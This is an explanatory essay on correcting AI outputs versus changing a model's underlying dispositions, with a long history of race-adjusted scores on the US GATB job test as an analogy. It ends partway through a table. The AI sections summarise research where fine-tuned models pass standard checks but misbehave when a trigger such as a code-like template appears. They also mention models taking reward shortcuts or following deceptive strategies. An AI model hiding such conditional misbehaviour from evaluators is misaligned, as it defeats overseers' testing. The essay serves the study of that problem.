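# Correcting AI outputs after the fact versus changing underlying dispositions

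## Correcting an output and changing what produces it

When an AI system gives bad outputs, its developer can correct the outputs or change whatever in the system produces them. Suppose a company uses a model to score résumés and finds that men get higher scores than women with comparable careers. The company could add five points to every woman's score, which would change the scores recruiters see but not how the model produces them. Or it could find the cause of the gap, perhaps a penalty for career breaks, and retrain the model until the penalty disappears. The two repairs might produce the same shortlist from this month's applicants, but their results could differ later if somebody drops the five points or uses the model for a job that nobody checked.

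Adding the five points is an output correction, which changes what a test or model reports without changing whatever produced the result. Retraining aims to change the model's disposition, meaning its stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones nobody has tested. Retraining can also leave the old tendency in place, so it is not always a deeper fix than adding the points.

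### How a language model is made and where a fix can go

A language model is a large network of numerical connections, called weights, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They then start the main training run, called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Whenever the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. The resulting model can continue almost any text, whether polite or vile.

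Further training shapes how the model answers. People write example answers for it to imitate, or rate its answers so that the algorithm can reinforce the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The product usually adds standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It often also has an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or answers and blocks or replaces some of them.

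A fix can go in at five places along this route.

| Place | What the developer changes | In the résumé case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Remove past hiring decisions that favoured men |
| Training signal | Which answers training rewards or penalises | Penalise score gaps between matched résumés |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the network while it computes an answer | Cancel the internal pattern that tracks the applicant's sex |
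| Instructions | The text that accompanies the task | Tell the model to ignore the applicant's sex |
| Output | The answer, once the model has given it | Add five points to women's scores |

Changes to the training data or the training signal alter the model's weights. Instructions and edits to activations fall between this and correcting an output. They change how the model arrives at an answer but leave the weights as they were, so the old behaviour can return once the developer removes the instruction or edit. Instructions can still change behaviour a great deal. *EigenBench* (2025) scored 25 combinations of five language models and five personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, on a measure of value alignment. The persona instruction accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for the other 21%.

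The evidence is mixed on whether earlier fixes hold better. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil a charter of rules through documents that the model reads during training, before it sees demonstrations of correct answers. When the researchers left two clauses of the charter out of the later demonstrations, the models followed those clauses inconsistently. The benefit shrank further when the researchers also replaced the documents' examples of models obeying the two clauses with general descriptions of such obedience. Bengio and colleagues find limits at every stage. Training on human ratings can produce flattery, and training against attacks requires examples of the attacks. Filters work very well against accidental harm and ordinary misuse, but some determined attackers still get past them.

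### Why good outputs do not establish a disposition

Philosophers usually explain dispositions with a glass. It is fragile even if it never breaks, because fragility concerns what would happen if something struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the common view that a glass wrapped in packing material remains fragile and that the packing only keeps a blow from breaking it. Philosophers call the packing a "masker", and an output correction looks much like one.

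Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, reject this description. They think the wrapped glass has lost the disposition to break when struck, and has only a disposition to break when struck without its packing. On either description, the glass breaks if somebody removes the packing and hits it. The same ambiguity arises with AI products. If a filter catches every poison recipe, the product has no tendency to give them out, though the model inside it does. It therefore matters whether a safety claim is about the model or the product.

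Whether language models have dispositions in a useful sense is an open question. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models' choices in navigation, medical triage and finance, and found that most models kept the same rank for caution across all three. But *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tested dozens of models with questionnaires and tasks, and attributed most of their apparent personality to the tests themselves. A model that favors one type of response whatever the question will appear to have a trait. Asking models about their tendencies does not solve this, since a tendency that a model reports on a questionnaire may not carry over to what it does, as *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) points out. Some models probably have some stable tendencies,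 but a single questionnaire or task is a poor way to find them.

A run of good answers does not show that a model's underlying disposition is good. Suppose two résumé-screening models are identical except that one deducts ten points when a résumé mentions a women's college. If a company tests either model on a hundred résumés that never mention one, it will get the same hundred scores, so it cannot tell from them which model it has bought.

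D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Developers look for a model with a low average error on data of the kind it was trained on, and they check it on examples held back from training. But many different models can have nearly the same low error. The check cannot distinguish between them, so the training procedure in effect picks one arbitrarily. The researchers trained models that differed only in such details as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting state. The models did equally well on held-back data but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. This happened in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Bad training data alone would not explain the divergence, because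 the models were trained on the same data.

Those were mostly specialised predictors, but a more recent experiment shows the same gap in chatbots after an attempted repair. Training a model on narrowly bad examples, such as computer code with hidden security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed remedies in *Conditional misalignment*, including diluting the bad examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

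The contrast was starker with insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations had a misalignment rate below 0.4% on the standard questions, even when the code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the researchers asked the same questions and told the model to fill in a template that looked like code, the rate rose to 22.3% in models trained on a mixture with just 20% insecure code. Models trained on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, also passed the standard test but failed when a prompt resembled code.

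The researchers planted these faults in a small and artificial setting, so the percentages are weak evidence about any product on sale. The remedies often lowered the rate of bad answers even when the cue was present. But a developer who had run only the standard questions would have concluded that the fault was gone.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, lists several possible causes of the same acceptable answer. The model may represent the relevant value in a stable way, have learned a rule of thumb tied to the look of a test, have found a shortcut to reward, or be following a deceptive strategy. Zare borrows Aristotle's distinction between a person who does right against a contrary inclination and one who has no such inclination, although an observer sees the same act. Testing is still useful, and Zare also says that no account of inner character can excuse a system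 that keeps causing harm. Bad outputs are good evidence of a bad disposition, at least when nothing outside the model caused them. Good outputs are weaker evidence of a good disposition, and their strength as evidence depends on how varied the tests were.

### Why employment testing is a useful comparison

From 1981, the US Employment Service had state job offices report test results by within-group norming, which ranks each person among members of the same racial or ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in 1991. It is an unusually clear example of correcting an output, because the test, the answers and the raw marks stayed the same and only the reported result changed. People argued over it on both statistical and legal grounds, and both kinds of argument have returned with AI.

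The statistical argument depends on validity, the correlation between test score and job performance, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). It also uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose a test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and an applicant scores 120. With a validity of 1, this applicant would perform one standard deviation above the average worker. With a validity of .30, the best guess is only 0.3 standard deviations above. If performance also follows a bell curve, the applicant then has about a 38% chance of performing below average, and someone who scores 80 has the same chance of performing above average.

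The figure of .30 comes from the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989). In it, a scientific committee estimated that the job offices' test, the General Aptitude Test Battery, had an average validity of .30, with validities between .20 and .40 for about nine in ten jobs.

The legal argument involves two concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of civil rights enforcement at the Justice Department, considered adjusting scores by race to be illegal disparate treatment. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice excludes one group far more often than another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* summarises, the Supreme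 Court treated a test with this effect as discriminatory unless the employer could prove that it related to the job. An employer whose test shows a large gap between groups can therefore face a disparate impact complaint if it uses the raw scores and a disparate treatment complaint if it adjusts them. The company with the résumé model is in the same position.

Critics of the adjusted scores also had an objection that had little to do with the law. Robert G. Holland, a newspaper editor in Richmond, Virginia, reported it in Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991). Clint Bolick, a lawyer at the Landmark Legal Foundation, told Holland that with race-norming nobody would ever address the reasons for low scores among black applicants: "It sweeps many problems under the rug." Holland named poor education and limited opportunities as the likely causes. Bolick assumed that the trouble lay in what happened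 to people before the test, but the scientific committee thought part of it lay in the test itself. A test that predicts weakly turns away many people who could do the job, and more of those mistakes fall on a group with lower average scores. If the committee was right, the adjustment compensated for a defect in the test and hid less than Bolick thought.

Thirty years later Jeff Wu, who then worked on fine-tuning language models, made a related complaint about AI. In the 2021 post *Filtering vs finetuning*, Wu asks how to build an anti-racist language model. One approach is filtering, by which Wu means removing racist documents from the training data, not screening the model's outputs. A user can still ask the filtered model for an essay defending a racist thesis, and the model may manage to write one by combining what it knows about essays with statements close to the thesis. The alternative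 is to keep the documents, so that the model has the knowledge, and then use fine-tuning, a second round of training, to teach it to argue against the thesis when asked for such an essay. Wu grants that this is harder, because someone has to decide what the model should do and people disagree about that. Wu argues that filtering sidesteps this decision. Wu draws a "very imperfect" comparison with raising a child, whom a parent should teach about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter. Wu also predicts that filtering will work less well as models get better at generalising, and that fine-tuning will work better as models need fewer examples.

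Bolick and Wu each object to a measure that lets people avoid a hard question. The one Wu criticizes is a change to the training data, which is about as far from the output as a fix can get. So a developer can evade a problem at any of the five places, no matter how far from the output.

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) also compare training a model to raising a child, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson. They consider the later round of training cosmetic, "lipstick on a pig", because the model formed most of its patterns of reasoning earlier. They propose rewriting the training text so that it carries values from the first word, but report no experiment.

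Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did run one, and it supports part of Wu's case. They trained small models either on clean web text or on the same text plus material from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. Without any correction, the model with 10% of its data from 4chan scored 49.5, while the clean model scored 41.4. They then steered the models by finding the pattern of internal activations that goes with toxic text and pushing the activations away from it while the model writes. Medium-strength steering lowered the clean model's score to 28.3 and the 4chan model's to 8.2, but somewhat reduced general language ability. The model with more exposure had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the steering more precise.

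That result fits Wu's advice to teach about racism first and correct afterwards, but the most effective correction was steering, which does not change the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning, which Wu favoured, did much less, leaving the clean model at 39.3 and the 4chan model at 37.6. With steering switched off, the 4chan model is still the more toxic of the two.

The comparison between job tests and AI may fail in some respects. An employment office could not retrain its applicants and had no control over the causes of a gap in schooling, whereas an AI developer owns the model that produces the faulty outputs. A test also only measures people, while a language model acts, and further training on corrected answers can change how it acts. Whether these differences make AI corrections easier or harder to defend depends on the case.

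A reader can find those details by asking four questions. The first is whether the problem was in the instrument, in the data behind it, or in something in the world that the instrument reported correctly. The second is where the agency or developer applied the correction. The third is whom it told. Holland writes that the Employment Service told none of the people who took its test between 1981 and 1990 about the adjustment, and people who do not know about a correction cannot contest it or allow for it. The fourth is what remained underneath the correction, which a reader can find out by removing it or by trying inputs that its designers did not have in mind.

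## Race-adjusted scores on a US government job test, 1981 to 1991

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) is a set of twelve short tests of skills such as vocabulary, arithmetic and finger dexterity, which the US Employment Service developed in the 1940s. The Service, part of the Department of Labor, supports the state job offices that match job seekers with employers. For decades those offices made little use of the test. Linda Gottfredson (1994), in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, gives two reasons: researchers had checked the test against job performance in only a few hundred occupations, and the offices scored it as a series of low cutoffs, which lost most of its predictive power.

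Both reasons lost their force around 1980. Two psychologists, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, had found a way to pool many small validity studies, and the Department concluded from such work that the GATB could predict performance in almost all of the 12,000 occupations in the US economy. Alexandra Wigdor, who directed the later scientific review of the programme, testified that the Department's researchers put the validity at about .50 (U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment*, 1993). At that validity, an employer would gain a good deal by hiring applicants strictly in order of score.

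The obstacle was that Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. An employer who hired from the top of the list would have taken few of either, and might then have had to defend the test in court. Gottfredson writes that the Employment Service feared most employers would rather not use the test at all. The Service also estimated that adjusted scores would cost the economy less than the cruder methods employers were already using to balance their workforces. So from 1981 it had job offices rank applicants from the top down, as the research recommended, but by scores adjusted for race.

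### From answers to a percentile

A job office first combined an applicant's test results into a cognitive, a perceptual and a physical coordination composite. It then weighted these composites differently for each of five job families to get five scores. Finally, it looked up each score in a table for the applicant's racial or ethnic group to find the applicant's percentile within that group. There were separate tables for black applicants, Hispanic applicants and "others", who were mostly white or Asian. Reason mentions another table for Native Americans.

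Accounts of the programme use a "raw score" of 300, which is a score before that last step. Gottfredson reports that for skilled trades such as toolmaking, a 300 became 79 for a black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. Reason magazine and the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* gave conversions of the same 300 for other kinds of work.

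| Kind of work | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists, cabinetmakers, toolmakers | 79 | 62 | 38 |
| Bookkeepers | 83 | 67 | 45 |
| Accountants, nurses, engineers, editors | 87 | 74 | 47 |
| Helpers in farming and manufacturing | 59 | 41 | 42 |

In the last row, a Hispanic applicant with a raw score of 300 came out a point below a white applicant with the same raw score, so the conversion did not help every group in every kind of work. Its effect was large elsewhere. In one job family, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both had a within-group percentile of 70, and the office would refer them to an employer as equals.

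### What applicants and employers knew

In December 1989 Larry Holman, who had lost his job when a factory closed in Iowa, took the GATB in Virginia, hoping to work for the James River Corporation. The handout that came with the test falsely said that an applicant with a 50 had done better than 49% of test-takers across the country. In fact, the office ranked applicants only against their own group. Holman's converted scores were low, and the company made his file inactive. Reason's article is fiercely critical of the programme, but it claims only that his unconverted scores might have been good enough for an interview.

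Accounts differ on what employers knew. The Los Angeles Times reported that nobody told them how the Employment Service compiled the scores. The committee that reviewed the programme for the National Academies found that employers received an explanation of the method, but not the conversion tables or the size of any adjustment. An employer who read the explanation would not have learned that two applicants who both scored 70 could be 44 raw points apart.

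The tables became public in the summer of 1990, when a government whistle-blower gave them to a Richmond newspaper. On 10 July Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Labor, announced a two-year suspension of the test itself. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the Department had not issued the final order when Congress banned score adjustments in 1991.

### Two kinds of fairness

The Justice Department had found out about the practice in 1986 and threatened to sue. It and the Labor Department agreed to stop expanding the programme until scientists had reviewed it. The National Research Council convened a committee, which spent two years re-analysing more than 700 studies of the GATB. In its 1989 report, the committee found the test useful but weak, with a validity of about .30 rather than the .50 the Labor Department had estimated, and recommended that the score adjustments continue.

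The argument for continuing the score adjustments depends on a distinction between two kinds of fairness. A test has predictive fairness if the same score predicts the same job performance in every group. Most testing specialists mean this when they call a test unbiased. A test has performance fairness if people who would do the job equally well have the same chance of selection, whatever their group.

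The committee illustrated the difference with a study of 91 white and 45 black working carpenters. The carpenters had taken the GATB, and their supervisors had rated them. The committee set an arbitrary pass mark on the test and an arbitrary line between good and poor workers.

| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
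| Poor workers | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

The columns bear on predictive fairness, because an employer sees the test result first and wants to use it to predict job performance. Among carpenters who passed, 60 of the 69 white carpenters (87%) and 8 of the 13 black carpenters (62%) were good workers. Among those who failed, half of the white carpenters and a quarter of the black carpenters were good workers. If anything, the test overrated black carpenters, and the committee called it predictively unfair to whites.

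Part of that difference comes from reducing the scores to pass and fail. White carpenters scored higher on average, so those who passed had probably passed by a wider margin, and comparing carpenters with the same score would show a smaller difference. Across all the GATB studies, the committee found that a given score predicted about the same performance in both groups and tended to overpredict slightly for black workers, so on that evidence the test was not biased against them.

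The rows are relevant to performance fairness. Of the 71 good white carpenters, 60 passed (85%), compared with 8 of the 16 good black carpenters (50%). Among carpenters who performed poorly, 45% of the white ones and 17% of the black ones passed. If these carpenters had been applicants, a good black carpenter would have had a 50% chance of rejection and a good white carpenter about 15%.

### Why a test cannot usually have both

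Such a conflict can arise even when the test is unbiased. For example, a test might give only high and low scores, with 60% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers doing the job well in both of two groups. If 80 out of 100 people in the first group score high, that group has 56 good workers, of whom 48 scored high. If only 20 out of 100 score high in the second, it has 44 good workers, of whom 12 scored high. An employer who hires all the high scorers and no one else will hire 86% of the good workers in the first group and 27% of those in the second.

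The employer could even this out by also passing 64 of the second group's 80 low scorers. About 86% of that group's good workers would then pass, as in the first group. But a pass would no longer mean the same thing in both groups, because only about 45% of the 84 people who passed in the second group would do the job well, compared with 60% in the first.

Two special cases escape the conflict. If the test predicted perfectly, every good worker would score high and no poor one would. If the two groups had the same spread of scores and performance, the errors would fall on them equally. The committee pointed out that the GATB met neither condition. (The same conflict reappears in machine learning as a dispute over equalised error rates.)

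The size of the adjustment that performance fairness requires depends on the test's validity, *r*. If the test predicts equally well for both groups, a gap of *m* between their average scores goes with a gap of only *rm* in average job performance, with both measured in standard deviations. A black worker who does the job as well as a white worker is therefore *rm* further above the black average for performance than the white worker is above the white average. Within each group, workers who perform better by *rm* score higher by *r* × *rm*, or *r*²*m*, on average. This closes part of the score gap and leaves (1 − *r*²)*m* between equally good black and white workers.

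The committee's performance-based adjustment adds exactly this amount to each minority score. With *r* at .30 and a gap of one standard deviation, it adds .91 of a standard deviation. Within-group norming adds the whole gap, so the two hardly differ for a test as weak as the GATB. The difference would grow if the test improved. At a validity of .50 the committee's adjustment would be .75 of a standard deviation, and at 1 it would be zero, but within-group norming would still add the whole gap.

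### What the adjustment cost

The committee then compared ways of choosing whom to refer, using 72 studies with results for each race. In these studies, the correlation between score and performance was only about .20. The committee assumed that 30% of applicants belonged to a minority, that their average score was .9 of a standard deviation below the majority average, and that the office referred the top 20% of majority applicants. It did the calculation once assuming that the test predicted performance equally well for both groups, and once assuming that it somewhat overpredicted black workers' performance.

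| Rule | Correlation, equal prediction | Minority applicants referred | Correlation, overprediction | Minority applicants referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | .22 | 4% | .23 | 3% |
| Within-group norming | .20 | 20% | .18 | 18% |
| Performance-based adjustment | .20 | 19% | .19 | 16% |

If the test predicted equally well for minority and majority applicants, within-group norming raised minority referrals fivefold and lowered the correlation by .02. The committee considered the exclusion caused by raw scores far out of proportion to the benefit to employers, but it acknowledged that employers would lose something under norming. The loss is trivial for an employer that takes one applicant in three, but noticeably larger for one with ten or twenty good candidates for each opening, especially if the test overpredicts. The Employment Service's older practice of referring people at random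 above a minimum score produced a lower correlation, .13 at best, and far fewer minority referrals than either adjustment.

The committee also considered changing the test itself. Under a legal settlement with the Golden Rule Insurance Company, the testers who license insurance agents in Illinois had to prefer questions on which black and white candidates differed least. A committee member who had followed the results there reported that the gap narrowed only modestly. The procedure also tends to discard questions of medium difficulty and those that best track the total score, so the test measures less well. Changing the test would have addressed something closer to the cause of the gap, but it would have helped minority applicants less than adjusting the scores did.

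### The committee's reservations

The committee endorsed score adjustment in principle but not the Employment Service's method. Adjusting by race might be illegal, and some applicants might claim minority status at the job office and drop the claim at the workplace. The conversion tables were also based on what the committee called "idiosyncratic convenience samples" of people already in work. The Service had calculated the score gap by pooling workers from different jobs, when it should have compared applicants for the same job and averaged the differences. The gap was below .65 of a standard deviation in a quarter of the 72 studies and above 1.10 in another quarter, so a single national correction would be too large for some jobs and too small for others.

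The National Academies committee was bluntest about disclosure, writing in its report that the practice of giving applicants within-group percentiles without saying so "is deceptive". It wanted applicants and employers to receive two numbers: the within-group percentile, labeled with the group, and the applicant's chance of performing better than the average worker, calculated from the unadjusted score. In its sample report, a black and a white applicant are both at the 50th percentile of their groups, but the black applicant has a 40% chance of above-average performance and the white applicant has a 50% chance. An employer could then see both the adjustment and how small a difference in expected job performance went with a large difference in test scores.

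The committee also suggested a compromise on referral. The job office would make one list by raw score and another by adjusted score, and refer everyone near the top of either. In the committee's example, an employer with two openings would see six people instead of the usual four. No white applicant would lose a referral, although each would face more competition, and the employer would choose between the two ideas of fairness.

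### The critics

Most personnel psychologists disliked the report. The critics included Mary Tenopyr, Gottfredson, her University of Delaware colleague Jan Blits, and Frank Schmidt, whose statistical method had helped make the programme possible.

Gottfredson used the committee's own example against it, calculating effects of score adjustment that it had not reported. If the job office raised black carpenters' scores until good black workers passed about as often as good white ones, six of the eight good black carpenters who had failed would now pass. But so would twelve poor ones, raising the number of false positives (poor workers who pass) from 5 to 17. The share of black carpenters classified correctly would fall from 71% to 58%. Of the black carpenters who passed, 55% would be poor workers, compared with 13% of the white carpenters who passed.

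The arithmetic is right, but the carpenters were an unusual group. Only 36% of the black carpenters counted as good workers, against 78% of the white ones, a performance gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. The usual gap is about .3 to .4, according to Portland State University's outline of a 1994 article by Paul Sackett and Steffanie Wilk. Suppose a job office used within-group norming and referred the top fifth of each group, with a validity of .30, a test gap of one standard deviation and a performance gap of .3. The black workers it referred would perform on average .12 of a standard deviation above the average white applicant and .30 below the white workers it referred. Employers might well notice that difference, but it is much smaller than the one among the carpenters.

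The critics also attacked performance fairness. It treats everyone above the line as equally good, although good white workers tended to outperform good black ones. It also requires good workers to pass at the same rate in each group and poor workers to fail at the same rate, and these two requirements usually conflict. After Gottfredson's adjustment, good carpenters of both races would pass at nearly the same rate, 87% and 85%, but 59% of poor black carpenters would pass, compared with 45% of poor white ones. Tenopyr added that the profession's 1985 testing standards endorsed the predictive definition of bias, under which the GATB was acceptable, and left fairness to society and politics.

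Another objection is that the remedy did not fit the fault. A weak test wrongly rejects low scorers of every race, as the committee itself stressed, but the adjustment did not help low-scoring white applicants who would have done the job well. Among black applicants, it most often helped those with higher scores, because an office that refers from the top score down reaches them first, even though the reason for adjusting was the wrongful rejection of low scorers. This seems the hardest objection to answer on the committee's own terms, since an adjustment for errors of prediction would not require knowing an applicant's race.

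The critics' more basic charge was that the committee had presented a value choice as science. The committee wrote in its summary that the uneven burden of error "provides scientific grounds for the adjustment of minority scores". Gottfredson replied that no statistic can show whether wrongly rejecting a good worker is worse than wrongly accepting a poor one, or how to weigh either against the claim of a higher-scoring applicant who loses a place. She wanted the committee to state the value it put on each outcome for each group. According to the National Association of Scholars' *The Score Test Rigging before Ricci*, Blits and Gottfredson, both members of the association, made a related complaint in 1990 that the committee had quietly redefined equal opportunity as proportionate results for each race.

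Gottfredson thought the adjustments harmed the people they favoured. She argued that "papering over" differences in skill impedes the search for other solutions, such as training or a change in the law.

Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also criticised the programme, but from the other side. He looked at GATB data for 47 jobs and wanted the Employment Service to stop using the test for referrals altogether. He called reliance on such tests an affirmative-action programme for whites, because they let through more white workers who would do the job badly and kept out more black workers who would do it well. The committee agreed that the tests made these errors but said Seymour was wrong to infer that the GATB underpredicted black workers' performance.

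### The defenders

Wigdor and John Hartigan, the report's editors, replied in a 1990 article, *The Case for Fairness*, and Wigdor and Sackett returned to the subject in 1993. Gottfredson thought the replies achieved little, but the defenders' position is stronger than she makes it look.

Gottfredson's charge of disguised politics is fair to the phrase about scientific grounds but less fair to the report as a whole, which says that psychometrics alone cannot settle the fair use of the test. The committee asks whether it is fair for the lower-scoring group to bear more of the error and answers "we think not", which is plainly a judgement. A whole chapter, the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, sets out the politics. Opponents of preferential treatment appeal to equality under the law, individualism and merit. Supporters answer that centuries of official discrimination left black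 Americans without an equal start, and some distinguish racial classifications meant to exclude people from those meant to include them. The statistics do establish who bears the errors, and a reader who dislikes the remedy still has to explain why that group should bear them.

Wigdor told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that the committee wanted an adjustment commensurate with the test's errors and had not recommended referring each race in proportion to its numbers. This only partly answers Blits and Gottfredson. A better test would need a smaller adjustment, but at the GATB's validity the two policies had almost the same effect, and the committee slightly preferred within-group norming because it was easier to run.

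Sackett and Wilk also describe a rationale from the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who held that each group's share of selections should match its share of the people who would succeed in the job. By that standard, if two groups differ by a full standard deviation on a test but by only about a third of that in job performance, the test will select too few people from the lower-scoring group. This mismatch is not evidence of bias, because an unbiased test with a validity of .30 would produce it, but it does show how much a weakly predictive test exaggerates the difference in job performance that matters to an employer.

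### Where the gap came from

The charge that adjustment hid a problem depends on what caused the gap, and the participants never agreed on the cause. Gottfredson held that the score differences came mainly from real differences in job-related skills and abilities. This claim is about what the test measured and doesn't explain how people came to differ. She also objected that the committee had simply asserted that continuing discrimination played a role. Seymour told the Los Angeles Times that more white applicants had attended schools that gave standardised tests and so knew the format. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights left the question open, saying that a gap in average scores can come from a biased test, unequal schooling or other causes, and can remain after every biased question has been removed.

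The gap in test scores was not constant. The American Prospect's *America's Next Achievement Test* (2001) shows that it narrowed in reading and mathematics between black and white 17-year-olds, and argues that closing it would probably do more for racial equality than any other measure with broad political support. The committee also warned that the supervisors' ratings might be biased, in which case nobody could say exactly how large the difference in job performance was.

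The formula (1 − *r*²)*m* is the same whatever the cause. It corrects for the weakness of the test and leaves in place the remaining difference in performance, which is *r* times the gap. Gottfredson's complaint is strongest for this remaining difference, because within-group norming removed it from the reported score along with the rest of the gap.

### The validity of the test since 2022

Much of this argument was about whether the validity was .30 or nearer .50. Blits and Gottfredson accused the committee of understating it, and so of inflating both the errors and the adjustment. Their main complaint was that the committee had declined to correct for restriction of range. A validity study usually covers people already in the job, not the applicants the employer turned away. The remaining scores are more alike, which lowers the correlation, so psychologists correct it upward. According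 to Gottfredson, two later analyses, one of them co-authored by Sackett, supported the critics.

Sackett changed his view in 2022, after he re-examined the standard estimates for many selection methods with Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens. They found that researchers had routinely overcorrected. In most of the studies, employers had not used the test in question to hire people, so the range of scores had shrunk much less than the corrections assumed. The new estimate for cognitive tests was .31, down from the standard .51. Other psychologists, including In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth, have disputed the reasoning, so the estimate may change again.

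If a validity of .31 is about right, the committee's estimate was sound and the critics' complaint that it had rigged the figure fails. For a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' scores, the performance-based adjustment would be .90 standard deviations, compared with .74 if the validity were .51. Adjusting scores would also sacrifice less expected performance, because the expected difference in performance between the groups would fall from about half a standard deviation to less than a third. The objections about individual rights, low-scoring whites and who should make the value choice do not depend on the validity figure.

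Low validity also weakens the case for using the test at all, adjusted or not, and for some jobs that case was weak from the start. Another chapter of the 1989 National Academies report covers five studies of the job family that includes toolmakers. In those studies, the correlation between score and performance averaged −.01 among 196 black workers and .05 among 624 nonminority workers. The samples are small, but this is the same job family in which the adjustment turned a score of 300 into 79, 62 or 38.

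After the adjustments ended in 1991, a National Academies board found that the GATB still had modest validity and still excluded minority applicants at a high rate. It doubted that new conversion tables or a computerised version would change either, and urged the Department of Labor to look for methods that predicted job performance better and excluded fewer people. In the 2022 ranking, the best predictor was the structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same questions, with a validity of .42.

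## The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores and what employers did instead

Before the 1991 ban, courts sometimes allowed score adjustment. In 1982 New York State gave an exam for promotion to prison captain to 32 minority candidates and 243 others. About half of the others passed, but only eight minority candidates did. Minority candidates had already sued the state over two earlier exams for prison officers, so this time it acted before anyone could sue. It graded the minority candidates on a separate curve, set so that their average score matched everyone else's. Eight more minority candidates passed, which made the two pass rates about equal, and the highest-scoring minority candidate moved to the top of the combined list.

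Nonminority candidates who had dropped down the list sued and won in the trial court, partly because the state had never tried to show that the exam was related to the job. In *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Commission* (1984), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reversed that decision, holding that a large gap in pass rates was enough to let an employer take race-conscious steps voluntarily. The court reasoned that making the employer wait for a ruling on the exam would only encourage lawsuits. The state could therefore correct the exam's results without finding out whether the exam was flawed, but the court sent the case back for a decision on whether the adjustment had harmed the other candidates unnecessarily.

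### What Congress banned

Gottfredson describes how the ban came about. After the National Academies committee defended score adjustment in 1989, staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, threatened to sue several Fortune 500 companies unless they adjusted their scores by race. She writes that the agency's chairman did not know about the threats, though she cites only her own earlier article for the episode. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the official record of a civil rights bill that Congress passed in 1990, and judges might later have read it as a requirement.

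President George H. W. Bush vetoed that bill. Its sponsors tried again in 1991 and were struggling to deny that they wanted racial quotas when the public learned of the passage about fairness. They agreed to ban score adjustment, and the ban had support from both parties and almost no opposition.

Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers and agencies, when selecting or referring people for a job or promotion, to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It contains no exception for weak tests or disclosed adjustments, so a job office that had followed the committee's advice and clearly labelled its adjusted scores would probably still have broken the law.

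The same Act wrote disparate impact into the statute. Under it, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. In 1989 the Supreme Court had shifted part of the burden of proof from employers to workers, and Congress shifted it back. The Act therefore increased an employer's legal risk from a racial gap in test results while banning score adjustment, the quickest way to remove the gap.

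Employers judged that danger by the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies had adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. An employer whose test has such an impact is supposed to validate it by producing evidence that the test predicts or represents job performance.

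An employer can break the rule even when the score gap is small. According to Portland State University's outline of Sackett and Wilk's article, a gap of .25 standard deviations is enough if the employer takes half of the majority applicants, and .14 is enough if it takes a tenth. With a gap of one standard deviation, an employer that takes the top half of white applicants takes about 16% of black applicants, less than a third of the white rate.

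Sackett and Wilk list seven ways to adjust scores. Section 106 clearly covers some of them, but whether it covers others depends on how a court reads "otherwise alter".

| Method | What the employer does | Position after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus points | Adds the same number of points to every score in one group | Banned |
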